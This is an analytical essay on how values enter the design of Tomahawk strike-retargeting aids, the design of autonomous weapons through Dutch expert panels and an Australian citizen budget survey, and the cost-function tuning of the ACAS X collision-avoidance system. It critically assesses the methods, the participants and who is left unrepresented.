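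An earlier project shows what settling such a matter by weights could look like. In 1995 LoPresto, Pollack and colleagues, in *Operator Support Concepts for Tomahawk Strike Management*, described prototypes that ranked the ways to recover when a missile failed. Options that launched no backup missiles came out ahead, as did those that diverted few missiles and took them from low-priority targets. For a future automatic mode, they suggested choosing the assignment of missiles that minimises

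E{w(i) × [PDE(i) − PDT(i)]²}

where PDE(i) is the expected probability of damaging target i, PDT(i) is the probability that the plan calls for, w(i) is a weight for the target's priority, and E stands for the expected value.

For example, suppose the plan calls for a probability of 0.8 at two targets, one with weight 3 and the other with weight 1. A missile failure leaves the more important target at 0.5, which gives a penalty of 3 × 0.3² = 0.27. If diverting a missile from the other target moves the shortfall there, the penalty drops to 1 × 0.3² = 0.09, so the computer diverts it. A hospital beside the more important target would not change this decision, because the formula has no term for it. LoPresto and colleagues wrote a program that could help an operator choose an approach angle with less risk to nearby buildings, but it was still separate from the prototype.

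Dividing the work has an advantage over this formula because a controller can take the hospital into account even if no programmer thought of it. However, the division doesn't determine how much scrutiny a strike gets. A weighted sum at least states the trade-off as a number that critics can challenge. When the work is divided, scrutiny depends on how long the controller spends on the choice, and a commander in a hurry can cut that time short. A superior can even skip the step by ordering the controller to use a particular missile, which the decision ladder explicitly allows.

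The design also limits the controller to choosing which missile to send. The new target arrives over an electronic data link, and someone else has already decided that it is worth hitting. The sample matrix includes a bridge and a factory, where civilians may well be present, but it shows only which missiles can reach them, how many missiles each target needs and how long remains to decide. Discrimination and proportionality mostly concern the choice of target, so a controller could examine every option carefully without considering either principle.

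The computer's search also involves choices about which missiles to list. If its rules allow any warhead powerful enough for the target, the list may include needlessly destructive missiles. If the rules exclude a missile by mistake, the controller probably won't notice. A list of all the feasible missiles is already level 2 on the ten-level scale, although Cummings and Guerlain label the controller's step level 1.

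### Who took part in the studies

The people in these studies were all users or stand-ins for users. Although there were no existing users, LoPresto and colleagues showed their prototypes to prospective Navy operators, who asked for features such as other ways to track a missile's progress. Cummings and Guerlain tested students. Cummings reports in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* that 42 Navy participants later used a computer simulation of the new interface.

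The people near the targets appear only in the conceptual part, through the two legal principles. The researchers didn't consult them or anyone who might speak for them in any of the studies, and the experiments didn't measure harm to them. The score in the Navy simulation combined the speed and accuracy of the controllers' decisions, so a controller could get a perfect score without thinking about civilians.

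The Navy simulation also raised doubts about whether busy controllers attend to the most urgent task. Cummings had argued that a higher workload can be worth accepting because it keeps operators engaged in the decision. In the simulation, performance fell as the scenarios became more complex and the number of missiles grew. Many participants also answered routine questions in a chat window while an urgent retargeting task waited, despite repeated instructions to give the chat the lowest priority.

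Cummings classed people as "chatty" if they were still answering messages ten seconds after a retargeting alert. Chatty people scored somewhat lower overall (a correlation of −0.29). The analysis was exploratory, but it shows that reserving a decision for a person doesn't ensure that the person will pay attention to it.

### Does the person catch the machine's mistakes?

The division of work protects the people near the target only if the controller notices when something is wrong. Kahn and colleagues tested a simple version of this in an aircraft-recognition experiment at West Point. Each participant had five easier rounds and five harder ones. In eight of the nine conditions, an algorithm or a human analyst gave advice after the participant's first answer. The advice was right in four of these conditions and wrong in the other four. The main analysis used only the easier rounds, in which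 participants could check the advice.

Cadets switched from a right answer to the algorithm's wrong one in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9% for the public. These percentages understate the problem because the trials include those in which the algorithm was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the predicted rate of following the advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

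Military training may not explain the gap. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the public in 2022, before ChatGPT made many people familiar with AI's mistakes. The public also averaged 52% in the practice rounds, about what guessing would give, while the cadets averaged 77%. Someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart has good reason to defer to advice. The adjustment for practice scores should account for part of this difference, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

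Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected the algorithm's correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures are probably inflated, though they would be a serious problem if accurate. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and an algorithm advised in four of the nine conditions, which would produce about 524 trials with algorithmic advice. Kahn and colleagues count 516, so they seem to include nearly all of them, even those in which the cadet already agreed with the advice. Many of the "rejections" may be cases in which people were already right and kept their answer.

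The result is moderately encouraging for the Tomahawk design. When cadets could check the advice, they rejected most of the wrong recommendations, though they still accepted about one in twelve. But they switched more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, even though this description had no connection with whether the advice was right. In real use, a supplier's claims about testing could weaken the scrutiny that the design relies on.

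Training also has limits. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. Making people answer for their decisions may help more. Cummings cites a flight-simulator experiment in which participants who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer errors of omission and commission. If the Navy wanted scrutiny from its controllers, it could require a short written reason for each choice of missile, but it would lose some of the speed it was trying to gain.

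Neither training nor accountability helps with information that the display leaves out. Kahn and colleagues blame the crew of the USS Vincennes for rejecting a correct identification, but Cummings puts much of the blame on the display, which didn't show how fast the aircraft's altitude was changing. The crew had to work this out by comparing readings during combat, and they believed that a climbing airliner was descending towards them. The cadets could at least see a wing and a tail, but the Tomahawk controller's matrix shows nothing about the people near the target, so even a controller who distrusts the software can't check what a strike would do to them.

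## Dutch expert panels and an Australian citizen survey on autonomous weapons

The Tomahawk researchers took their values from the law of war and tested their designs on students and naval personnel. Two later projects asked people outside the design team what they wanted from a weapon. In a Dutch study, small panels of specialists discussed one battlefield scenario online. In an Australian survey, nearly 2,000 residents designed a submarine and a drone on a fixed budget.

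Both projects concern systems with some autonomy, which can act without waiting for a person and so go beyond decision support. But participants compared options ranging from a weapon that only gives advice to one that attacks on its own, so their answers also show how much of a decision people would leave to software.

### Six options for an armed aircraft

Verdiesen and Dignum (2023), in *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment*, used a procedure called value deliberation. Participants rank a set of options, discuss the values at stake and rank the options again. The procedure is related to the Delphi method, in which anonymous experts work towards a consensus over several rounds. In value deliberation, participants talk to each other directly, and the aim is to understand each other's positions, not necessarily to agree.

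In the scenario, soldiers are clearing a road of improvised bombs while an aircraft armed with missiles flies itself overhead to protect them. Its software can recognise faces, weapons and explosives. The aircraft detects movement behind a large rock 300 metres from the soldiers. Participants compared six options for what should happen next.

| Option | What the weapon does | Rank before discussion | Rank after discussion |
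|---|---|---|---|
| A | Recognises weapons aimed at the soldiers and warns them | 1 | 1 |
| B | Recognises the weapons and asks permission to attack | 2 | 2 |
| C | Recognises the weapons and attacks by itself | 4 | 5 |
| D | Identifies three armed people as members of an enemy group, with 99% confidence, and attacks by itself | 5 | 4 |
| E | Makes the same identification, shares it with the commander and asks permission to attack | 3 | 3 |
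| F | None of the options is acceptable | 6 | 6 |

Option A is decision support in the ordinary sense. A person still decides whether to attack in B and E, but not in C and D.

Participants in the full eight-step procedure normally formulate the options themselves, but here Verdiesen and Dignum supplied them. Three days before the meeting, each participant received a survey, wrote down an advantage and a disadvantage of every option and ranked all six. At the online meeting, they picked the values relevant to each option from a list of 16 and marked whether the option promoted or threatened each one. They then discussed these values, ranked the options again, compared the rankings and evaluated the process.

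Verdiesen and Dignum used a Borda count to combine the individual rankings, adding up the positions each option received. A first place counted as one point and a last place as six, so the option with the lowest total was the most acceptable. They calculated the totals only after the meetings, so the panels never discussed how their joint ranking had changed.

Fourteen of the 33 invited experts took part in the panels, six in one and eight in the other. Two people filled in part of the survey at the wrong time, leaving 12 usable sets of answers. Going by the reported percentages, these came from four researchers, three people at the Dutch Ministry of Defence, two policymakers, two people from industry and one from a non-governmental organisation (NGO). The results of at least one panel therefore include nobody from an NGO.

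The early warning came first in both rankings, and Verdiesen and Dignum report that participants also trusted it most. The two options that require permission came next, ahead of both forms of automatic attack. But a warning leaves soldiers to deal with the threat after they learn that someone is aiming at them, and participants listed a late response among the main disadvantages. Other disadvantages included automation bias, false identifications and the dehumanisation of the target.

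The ranking doesn't show whether the panels would accept an automatic attack. A participant who accepts only the warning can still rank F last, because F means rejecting every option, including the warning. F's last place shows only that participants generally found at least one option acceptable. To learn which options they would accept, a designer would have to ask about each one separately.

### Did the discussion inform or sway?

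The discussion changed the panels' joint ranking in one place. They preferred an attack based on weapon recognition (C) to one that also relied on facial recognition (D) before the discussion, but preferred D afterwards. When the weapon needed permission to attack, they preferred the version without facial recognition both before and after. Perhaps an extra identification seems more valuable when no person will check the target. With 12 people, this could also be chance.

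A small change in individual rankings can reverse the result of a Borda count. If C led D by one point, a single participant who had ranked C just above D could put D ahead by swapping them, because the swap would change the gap by two points. Some participants told Verdiesen and Dignum that they had deliberately changed their order, while most said that they had not changed it or had not intended to. Verdiesen and Dignum suggest that the discussion influenced some people without their noticing. That is possible, but the deliberate changes alone could have produced the whole shift.

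The study also had no comparison group that ranked the options twice without a discussion in between. People often answer the same question a little differently the second time, especially when several options seem about equally bad, so the result is only weak evidence that discussion changed people's minds. Verdiesen and Dignum call the change minor but still conclude that discussing values leads people to see the options differently.

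If the discussion did change people's views, it would matter whether they had learned something or just deferred to a confident speaker. One participant said the discussion changed how she read the options, which sounds like learning. The 99% confidence figure in D and E is a harder case. A computer vision expert considered 99% too uncertain and thought the figure made the system harder to understand, while military participants who were not experts in the field took it as a sign of greater reliability.

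If the expert had persuaded the others, D should have become less acceptable, but it moved up. The expert may have sat in only one of the panels, so this doesn't prove that the group ignored the better-informed view. In such a case, a facilitator could check who changed their ranking, what reason they gave, and whether that reason rests on a correct understanding of the technology.

Verdiesen and Dignum defend the size of their panels with the concept of information power, the idea that a qualitative study needs fewer participants when those participants have more relevant knowledge. Their question was narrow, their participants were specialists, and there are few such specialists to recruit. Verdiesen and Dignum add that lay people might well rank the options differently and choose other values.

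This defence is much stronger for the discussion than for the ranking. A few specialists can raise most of the considerations that matter, and these panels noticed that the list of 16 values left out distinction, necessity and precaution, all principles of the law of war. That is useful for a designer to know before building anything. The ranking is much less useful, because another 12 people could easily order the six options differently. Verdiesen and Dignum also asked four outside experts to comment on the results. The two who replied said they could use the results in their work, but this doesn't show that other people would rank the options the same way.

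### From interviews to a menu

The Australian project also began with a few specialists, but used them to prepare a much larger survey. *Value Sensitive Design Meets Participatory Value Evaluation for Autonomous Systems in Defence* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Spruit and colleagues, 2023) describes these early stages. The project's eventual aim is an ethical framework for developers of autonomous military systems. The Australian government funded the work through a defence research centre.

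The researchers chose whom to involve using critical systems heuristics, Ulrich's method of boundary questions. Their list of stakeholders included soldiers, engineers, Australian citizens and citizens of hostile nations, but they did not manage to consult them all. They excluded serving members of the Australian Defence Force and people outside Australia because including either group would have complicated the university's ethics approval and delayed the project beyond its funding. Former military personnel could still take part.

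The team invited 18 people from industry, NGOs and universities to an interview, and seven took part. It asked them about threats to Australia, because what people see as a threat reveals something they value. All seven were worried about climate change, which the team had not expected. The interviews also suggested that people over 60 needed to be consulted, because their experience of digital technology differs from younger people's.

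The next stage was a group decision room, an anonymous discussion held through software. Of 46 people invited, 17 joined a two-hour online session under fruit and animal nicknames. They typed their ideas on virtual sticky notes at the same time, so nobody had to wait for a senior colleague to finish speaking. This format makes it harder for people with high rank or forceful personalities to dominate, so it might reduce the deference found in the Dutch panels. Only one participant gave an age of 60 or over, despite what the interviews had suggested.

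The participants listed threats, proposed autonomous systems that could counter them and wrote down 51 relevant values. They then matched values to systems, separated the essential values from the desirable ones and turned them into requirements. For a drone that drops bombs, the requirements included a log of its decisions, a request to a human before it attacks and a designated person who answers for the outcome. The participants also identified a conflict between keeping a human in the loop and responding quickly, which they attributed mainly to distrust of the machines' abilities.

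Soldiers might have had more to say about this conflict. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) describes a simulation in which military personnel worked with a robot, followed a week later by a workshop on their values. Having a person approve many of the robot's activities created a lot of communication, so the researchers added a requirement to limit it. People who have just spent a session answering a robot's requests know something about how much work human control takes that a civilian is unlikely to guess. At the workshop, the participants discussed how to balance good relations with local citizens against those citizens' privacy.

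### Two weapons on a budget

The Australian team then used participatory value evaluation, a survey method that economists developed to assess government policy. Respondents see a set of options and their effects, choose among them within a limit such as a budget, and explain their choices in writing. The method aims "to put citizens into the shoes of a policy maker", a phrase that *How to build a campfire?* (2026) quotes in its account of a Dutch heating project.

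The limit can be points instead of money. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) analyses a version in which 1,376 people divided 100 points among six energy policies for the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. In the Australian survey, every design feature had a price. UNSW Canberra (2023), the university campus where the project was based, describes a cost meter that went into the red when a design became too expensive. Respondents then had to give something up before submitting their answers.

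Australian residents from an online panel (n = 1,980) completed the survey between March and May 2023. The team weighted the responses to match the population by age, gender and education. The budget covered at most about a quarter of the available options.

The first task was an autonomous submarine for clearing mines. By default, it detonates a suspected mine on its own when its certainty reaches 99%. Respondents could use sliders to add human control, more sonar sensors, more parts from Australia and its allies, or more batteries. For human control, 31% kept the default, and 61% moved the slider one step, so that the submarine would need permission when its certainty was below 99%. Another 6% wanted permission to be required every time, and 1% chose the maximum, which added hourly monitoring.

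Human control was the value that respondents raised least often, but more than two thirds still raised it somewhat. Respondents usually chose to let the submarine act on its own when its confidence was high and refer the decision to a person when it was low. This division of work partly resembles that of the Tomahawk prototype, although here the person checks only the doubtful cases.

The second task concerned a drone that drops bombs. The team told respondents that the drone had hit the intended target in 98% of cases, and offered them seven optional features to buy. The team then used a statistical method called latent class analysis to group respondents who made similar choices into three clusters. The table gives the percentage who bought each feature, overall and in each cluster.

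| Feature | All respondents | Cluster without human decisions (58% of respondents) | Emergency-communication cluster (23%) | Human-decision cluster (19%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video recording of bombings | 40 | 42 | 34 | 38 |
| Emergency communication system | 39 | 28 | 100 | 0 |
| Extra battery power | 32 | 45 | 0 | 29 |
| Human-assisted decisions | 28 | 0 | 42 | 99 |
| Geographical restriction | 26 | 30 | 16 | 23 |
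| Clasp for spreading seeds | 18 | 25 | 0 | 18 |
| Swarm mode | 10 | 16 | 3 | 0 |

The percentages add up to 193, so the average respondent bought slightly fewer than two of the seven features. If people had bought that number at random, about 28% would have bought each one. Human-assisted decisions, at 28%, did about as well as chance would predict, so the other 72% did not necessarily reject them. Video recording did clearly better than chance.

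The clusters show a division that the average does not. Nobody in the largest cluster bought human-assisted decisions, while almost everyone in the smallest did. A designer who chose the two most popular features would produce a drone with a camera and an emergency communication system. Hardly anyone in the human-decision cluster would recognise this design as their own, because none of them bought the communication system.

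Responses to the submarine task fell into four clusters. Most respondents (69%) made moderate improvements to every feature. Another 15% concentrated on batteries and added very little human control, while 8% did the reverse, moving the human-control slider about 70% of the way. The remaining 9% improved nothing. Some of them may have had trouble with the sliders or lost interest, so their answers shouldn't be read as a deliberate choice of the default design.

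### Why stated opposition predicted so little

Before the design tasks, the team asked respondents what they thought of technologies that can detect and strike a target with little or no human intervention. Of those asked, 54% supported developing them, 33% did not and 13% didn't know. Many of the opponents spent their budget on something other than human control.

The size of each cluster and the opinions within it give a rough estimate of how opponents and supporters were distributed. About half of the opponents were in the cluster that chose no human decisions for the drone, compared with about 63% of the supporters. For the submarine, only about one opponent in eight was in the cluster that put human control first. Opposition made a difference that was detectable in the statistical model, but it would be a poor predictor of any one person's design.

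One reason is that most of the opposition was conditional. The 33% consisted of 25% of respondents who objected unless the machines were better than humans at detecting and striking targets, and only 8% who objected even then. Someone in the larger group who read that the drone hits the intended target 98% of the time could conclude that it already meets the condition.

Respondents also had different ideas about how to prevent harm. Many who bought sensors and batteries explained that a submarine that works properly is less likely to hurt anyone by accident. Others distrusted the technology and wanted a person to catch its mistakes. A cautious respondent could reasonably spend the budget on better equipment or on human oversight.

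The setting also mattered, as 23% of respondents who added no human control to the submarine chose human-assisted decisions for the drone. This may be because the submarine works deep underwater while the drone carries bombs over places where people live, a difference respondents often mentioned in their written comments. The team is cautious about comparing the numbers because the tasks also differed in their features and format. Everyone designed the submarine first, which could also have affected the drone choices. Boxebeld's (2025) doctoral thesis on the method includes a review of such ordering effects in choice experiments.

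The most important reason, though, is that the opinion question is about whether a country should develop such weapons, while the design task is about how to improve them, given that it will. Someone who opposes a new motorway can still prefer noise barriers to flower beds if it is built anyway. That preference doesn't show that their opposition was insincere or would disappear once they thought about costs.

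The Australian team prefers constrained choices because of hypothetical bias, the tendency to overstate how much a value matters when supporting it requires no sacrifice. Nearly everyone favours accountability, reliability and human control in the abstract, but with a budget, respondents have to say which they would give up, as governments routinely must. This is a strong argument for using a budget to weight competing features.

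The Australian survey is a weaker argument for using a budget to decide on limits. It had no option to cancel the drone or to leave the bombs off. A respondent who thought that no machine should ever choose a human target could buy the human-assisted feature, but so could someone who only slightly preferred it to a second battery, and their answers would look the same. Designers therefore need to ask about people's values without constraints as well as giving them choice tasks. *How to build a campfire?* describes a survey in Utrecht that combined general questions of this kind with two choice tasks.

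Designers can also misread people's choices when they guess at the reasons. The Australian team included video recording to represent accountability, but respondents rarely gave that reason. They more often wanted to verify what the drone had hit, settle disputes or improve later versions. A designer who took the 40% as support for accountability might store the videos for a court, when many respondents wanted engineers to watch them. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* addresses this by estimating what people value from their written reasons as well as their choices.

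### Who set the menu and the prices

A budget forces people to make trade-offs, but someone else has decided how many units each feature uses. An invented example shows how much this can matter. A respondent has 10 units to spend and values four features as follows.

| Feature | Worth to the respondent | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Human-assisted decisions | 9 | 6 |
| Video recording | 7 | 4 |
| Extra battery | 5 | 3 |
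| Emergency communication | 5 | 3 |

This respondent values human-assisted decisions most. Buying them with video recording uses the whole budget of 10 and gives a total worth of 16. Video, battery and communication together also cost 10 but give a total of 17, so the respondent leaves out human-assisted decisions. If the price of human-assisted decisions drops to 4, the best choice is to buy them with the battery and the communication system, for a total of 19. The respondent's values are the same in both cases, but an analyst who looked only at the choices would reach opposite conclusions about how much the respondent values human control.

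The Australian team consulted experts on autonomous systems to make its prices realistic. This is reasonable for batteries and sensors, but human control is harder to price in dollars. Operators need salaries and training, but the participants in the group decision room were worried about response time, and the soldiers in the robot simulation had to cope with a stream of requests. A respondent who sees only a dollar cost can't judge whether human control is worth a slower response.

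Showing different prices to different respondents would help separate what people value from what they can afford. The size of the budget is also debatable. In an early Dutch use of the method, some respondents could raise taxes to enlarge the budget, or shrink it and receive a rebate. They could also delegate the decision to an expert or a group of fellow citizens. Delegating would have suited the Australian respondent who wrote, "Do not ask every day average people such technical and calculated questions". Other respondents enjoyed the task, and one was pleased that somebody wanted to discuss compromise.

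Most of the options came from the 17 people in the group decision room, and the researchers filled some gaps. Participants in that session had also worked on a drone that plants trees, which reflected their concern about the climate. The team left it out of the survey and chose the submarine and the bomb-dropping drone, partly to compare a defensive system with an offensive one. That choice makes sense for research on military ethics, but it meant that the 1,980 respondents could not say whether they would prefer to spend the money on planting trees.

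The drone menu had no feature that directly raised the 98% hit rate. It also did not offer compliance with the law of war as an option, although participants in the group session had listed it as a requirement. The second omission is easier to defend. An army may not deliberately attack civilians, whatever features citizens prefer, so legal compliance belongs among the thresholds that every design must meet.

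The survey gives a fairly good picture of how Australians divide over these particular features, which the Dutch panels could not provide. But a large sample doesn't correct for a concern missing from the list of features. If the small session behind the survey overlooked one, the 1,980 respondents could raise it only in their written comments. The two methods would work better together, with several small panels of different people checking the list before a large survey tests it.

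The Australian team sought advice on the survey's design from people who might find the format difficult, including neurodiverse people and Indigenous groups, but these attempts failed. The absence of this advice is noticeable because Boshuijzen-van Burken, quoted by UNSW Canberra, asks how a drone could know that the land below it is sacred. The geographical restriction might have covered sacred sites, but respondents would have had to think of that themselves.

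Neither project measured whether the preferred design prevents harm. The Dutch panels wanted a system that warns soldiers and leaves the response to them, but a warning only helps if it improves how they act. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, tested a related kind of help in 2024. Participants in simulated battlefield scenes decided whether to shoot, with or without software that labels objects on the screen. The software made no significant difference in simple scenes, where people felt confident in what they could see. It might matter more when visibility is poor or the situation is confusing, as it could be with three people behind a rock.

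### The people the weapon may strike

Boshuijzen-van Burken uses electric cars to show why designers need to look beyond users. Manufacturers made the cars quiet, which suits drivers, but pedestrians can't hear them coming, and blind people are at particular risk. Some countries now require the cars to make a sound. People on the ground below a bomb-dropping drone are in a similar position to the pedestrians, but the survey asked residents of Australia, the country that would own the drone, rather than the people below it.

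Those residents have a good claim to be consulted. They pay for the weapon, the armed forces act in their name, and their children may serve alongside it. Some could also be at risk, because Australia might use such systems to defend its territory. Respondents were also concerned about strangers. Several wanted a human to make sure the drone would not kill innocent people, and one worried that the supposed attackers might turn out to be on "a party boat or something".

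But a designer can't infer what people would choose from others' concern for them. The survey measures how much of one good a person would give up for another, which depends on who bears the loss. An Australian who gives up human-assisted decisions for a longer-lasting battery gets a more dependable drone, but if the drone misidentifies a target abroad, a family there suffers the harm. That family might value human judgement very differently, or might care most about something the survey didn't offer, such as compensation or a way to report a mistaken strike.

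The written answers suggest that many respondents were far from that position. They thought about Australia's remoteness, its unreliable phone coverage and the danger of relying on foreign suppliers. Some chose the emergency communication system because they remembered losing contact during bushfires. These concerns are sensible for people who expect the drone to protect them, but they are of very little help in understanding what it is like to live underneath it.

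The Dutch panels similarly had nobody assigned to speak for the people behind the rock. About a third of the participants had seen war or been in a conflict zone, which probably made the discussion more realistic. But the scenario describes the people behind the rock as armed and hostile, at least in the versions that rely on facial recognition, so it leaves out the most difficult possibility, that the software has identified the wrong people. One participant did object to the facial recognition on privacy grounds, and others mentioned false identifications.

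Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues acknowledge that they left out important stakeholders, and suggest that later research include serving members of the defence force and, ideally, citizens of foreign nations. After the survey, the team recommended repeating it in countries that have military partnerships with Australia, such as NATO members. Repeat surveys could reveal disagreements before allied forces use such systems together, but they would mostly add people whose own governments might operate the drone.

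Including people from places where the drone might strike would be harder, and an ethics committee would be right to ask how the researchers would protect them. The team could start with refugees in Australia who have lived through air attacks and are willing to talk about them. They would be imperfect representatives of people in a future war, but they might know things that would change the menu, such as which ordinary activities look suspicious from the air.

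## Aircraft collision warnings: safety against unnecessary alerts

The Australian survey put a price on each design feature, so respondents had to decide which were worth buying. Engineers who design aircraft collision warnings make a similar trade-off between safety and unnecessary alerts. ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began researching in 2009, assigns a penalty to every alert and issues one only if the expected drop in collision risk outweighs that penalty. The objective is an explicit formula, so critics can ask how much safety the designers would give up for fewer interruptions.

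Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is meant to replace the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners around the world must carry. The United States required TCAS after collisions above San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that both systems give two kinds of warning. A traffic advisory tells the pilots that another aircraft is close and helps them look for it. A resolution advisory tells them to climb, descend or hold a certain vertical speed. The pilots keep the controls, but their procedures put a resolution advisory ahead of the air traffic controller's instructions, so the software comes close to making the decision.

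TCAS follows rules that experts wrote by hand. It extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines and checks how close they would come. If that is too close, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent, assuming the pilot reacts after five seconds, and picks the direction that leaves more space. It then gives the mildest advice in that direction that still leaves enough space.

These rules produce many unnecessary alerts. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that more than 80% of TCAS alerts occur during normal operations. Around busy American airports, about half come from encounters in which one aircraft passes 500 feet above or below another while the pilots keep apart by eye, a normal procedure. A pilot who gets many such alerts may trust the next one less, and a sudden climb can upset the controller's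 plan for other traffic. TCAS is also hard to fix because its rules interact. Its latest version, 7.1, contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate.

### Whose interests the measures represent

Two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, publish the specifications for these systems. Their committees work by consensus. Katz and colleagues list the participants as regulators, manufacturers, pilots' and controllers' unions, system designers and aircraft operators such as airlines. The list doesn't include passengers, although they would be most of the people killed in a collision.

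The designers measure performance in three areas. For safety, they count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. The risk ratio is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it, so a lower ratio is better. This measure reflects the interests of passengers, crews, and the regulators who answer for public safety.

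The designers measure disruption of traffic by counting alerts in encounters that weren't dangerous, with special attention to alerts that make an aircraft climb or descend. Controllers and airlines have the most obvious interest in keeping these numbers low. The designers measure acceptability to pilots by counting advice that pilots find confusing or hard to believe, such as reversals ("climb" followed by "descend") and crossings (instructions to pass through the other aircraft's altitude).

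Passengers are much better represented here than the people near a Tomahawk's target, whose safety was not part of the controller's score. Passenger safety has its own measure. Pilots also sit on the committees, and because they would die in the same crash, their unions are fairly good proxies for passengers on collision risk. The unions are less reliable on how many alerts a crew should tolerate, because pilots bear that burden and passengers mostly don't notice it.

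People in small private aircraft benefit less from the system. Most of these aircraft carry no collision avoidance system, so a better formula for airliners helps the people in them only when the other aircraft is an airliner. Katz and colleagues estimate that small private aircraft have a mid-air collision about once in 4 million flight hours in the United States, compared with about once in 650 million for jet airliners worldwide.

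### From costs to a table of advice

The ACAS X cost function assigns a large penalty to a near collision and smaller penalties to starting an alert, strengthening it (for example, from a climb of 1,500 feet per minute to 2,500) and reversing it. The software looks for the advice with the lowest expected penalty.

In an invented example, designers assign a penalty of 1 to a near collision, which has a probability of 0.02 without an alert and 0.002 with one. The expected penalty without an alert is therefore 0.02. If the alert itself carries a penalty of 0.01, the expected penalty of alerting is 0.01 + 0.002 = 0.012, so the system alerts. If the alert carries a penalty of 0.02, the total is 0.022 and the system does not alert. The two options are equal when the alert penalty is 0.018, which means the designers treat about 56 alerts as being as bad as one near collision.

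A real system can also wait and decide later. Suppose that in nine out of ten such encounters the other aircraft turns away within ten seconds and the danger passes. In the tenth it keeps coming, and the probability of a near collision rises to 0.2. Because an alert would then be late, it would cut the probability only to 0.04. With an alert cost of 0.01, the expected cost of waiting is 0.1 × (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.005, which is less than the 0.012 for alerting at once, so the system waits.

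Over 1,000 of these encounters, waiting avoids 900 alerts but raises the expected number of near collisions from two to four. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the penalty assigned to each alert. If the penalty were below about 0.0022, the system would alert immediately. An engineer who adjusts this penalty decides how much extra risk people on board should bear so that crews and controllers are interrupted less often.

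ACAS X makes the same kind of comparison for a very large number of situations. Each situation is defined by the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of both aircraft, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are dangerously close horizontally. The computer uses dynamic programming, a method for planning a sequence of decisions, and works backwards from the last moment. For each situation and each possible piece of advice, it averages the penalties of the situations that could follow, weighted by their probability, and adds the penalty for the advice. It stores the results in a table, then moves one step further back in time.

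The computer does all of this before the aircraft takes off. In flight, the software estimates both aircraft's positions once per second, looks up the penalty for each possible piece of advice in the table, and chooses the one with the lowest penalty. Because its sensors are imperfect, it averages the table entries over several possible positions.

In a simplified example from Katz and colleagues, the system stays silent just before a collision when neither a climb nor a descent could prevent it, because an alert would add a penalty without saving anyone. This follows from the model, but the model could be wrong about what a pilot can still do in the last few seconds, and a passenger might well prefer a useless warning to none.

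ACAS X uses both a weighted sum and the maximin rule, which it applies when several aircraft pose a collision threat at once. It evaluates each possible manoeuvre against each aircraft and chooses the one with the best worst-case outcome. This prevents it from avoiding two aircraft by flying close to a third.

### Nine rounds of tuning

The method gives the best advice for a given set of costs, but someone has to choose those costs. Holland and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory chose them by trial and error, in nine rounds over fifteen months. In each round they computed a new table, tested it on millions of simulated encounters and more than 100,000 recorded ones, and compared the results with those of TCAS. They then ranked the problems and changed the costs that seemed responsible.

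The early versions were safer than TCAS, but pilots would have hated them. The first reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it did so ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite, so the system never issues a second reversal, even if it would prevent a collision. That may be sensible, since a pilot who hears "climb, descend, climb" may follow none of it.

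The first three versions also gave fewer alerts than TCAS overall, but more climb and descent alerts, which are disruptive. In response, the team raised the general penalty for an alert and added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advice and what the aircraft was already doing. The next six versions replaced many climb and descent alerts with milder advice, such as levelling off.

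| Measure | Who has the most direct interest | Change from TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | Passengers, crews, regulators | Down 59% (from 3.60% to 1.48%) |
| All alerts | Pilots, controllers, airlines | Down 59% |
| Disruptive alerts | Pilots, controllers | Down 28% |
| Reversals | Pilots | Down 65% |
| Altitude crossings | Pilots, controllers | Down 53% |
| Strengthened advice | Pilots | Up 6% |

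The paper is inconsistent about the drop in all alerts. Its summary and its table of results give 59%, while the body gives 50%. The breakdown by operator supports the higher figure. Alerts fell by 62% for major airlines, 64% for regional airlines and 52% for business jets, and no weighted average of these three numbers can be as low as 50%. (The text and the table also disagree about reversals, with 68% in one and 65% in the other.)

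Even 59% may be too optimistic. The recorded encounters came from a programme that monitors TCAS resolution advisories, so TCAS had issued an alert in most of them. The recordings would probably miss encounters in which ACAS X would alert but TCAS did not. The team separately simulated common procedures, which helps, but the headline figure comes from the recordings.

According to later FAA figures cited by accident investigators, ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, improves safety by 20% and reduces alerts by 65%. The 2013 results, which showed a 59% safety improvement, are therefore a poor guide to how the finished system divides its gains between safety and fewer alerts. The smaller improvement doesn't prove that the designers gave up safety during development, because the studies may have used different encounters.

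The team adjusted the costs until the system behaved acceptably, and never claimed that they measured how much a reversal matters to a pilot or a near collision matters to a passenger. Understanding which values the system serves therefore requires studying the costs together with the results they produce.

### The rule that nothing may get worse

ACAS X had to perform at least as well as the older system, TCAS, on every measure, which limited the trial and error.

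The rule avoids some of the usual objections to weighted sums because nobody has to say how many reversals are as bad as a collision. Each party can also see that the new system won't leave it worse off by the measure it cares about most, which matters when a committee needs the consent of pilots, controllers, manufacturers and regulators.

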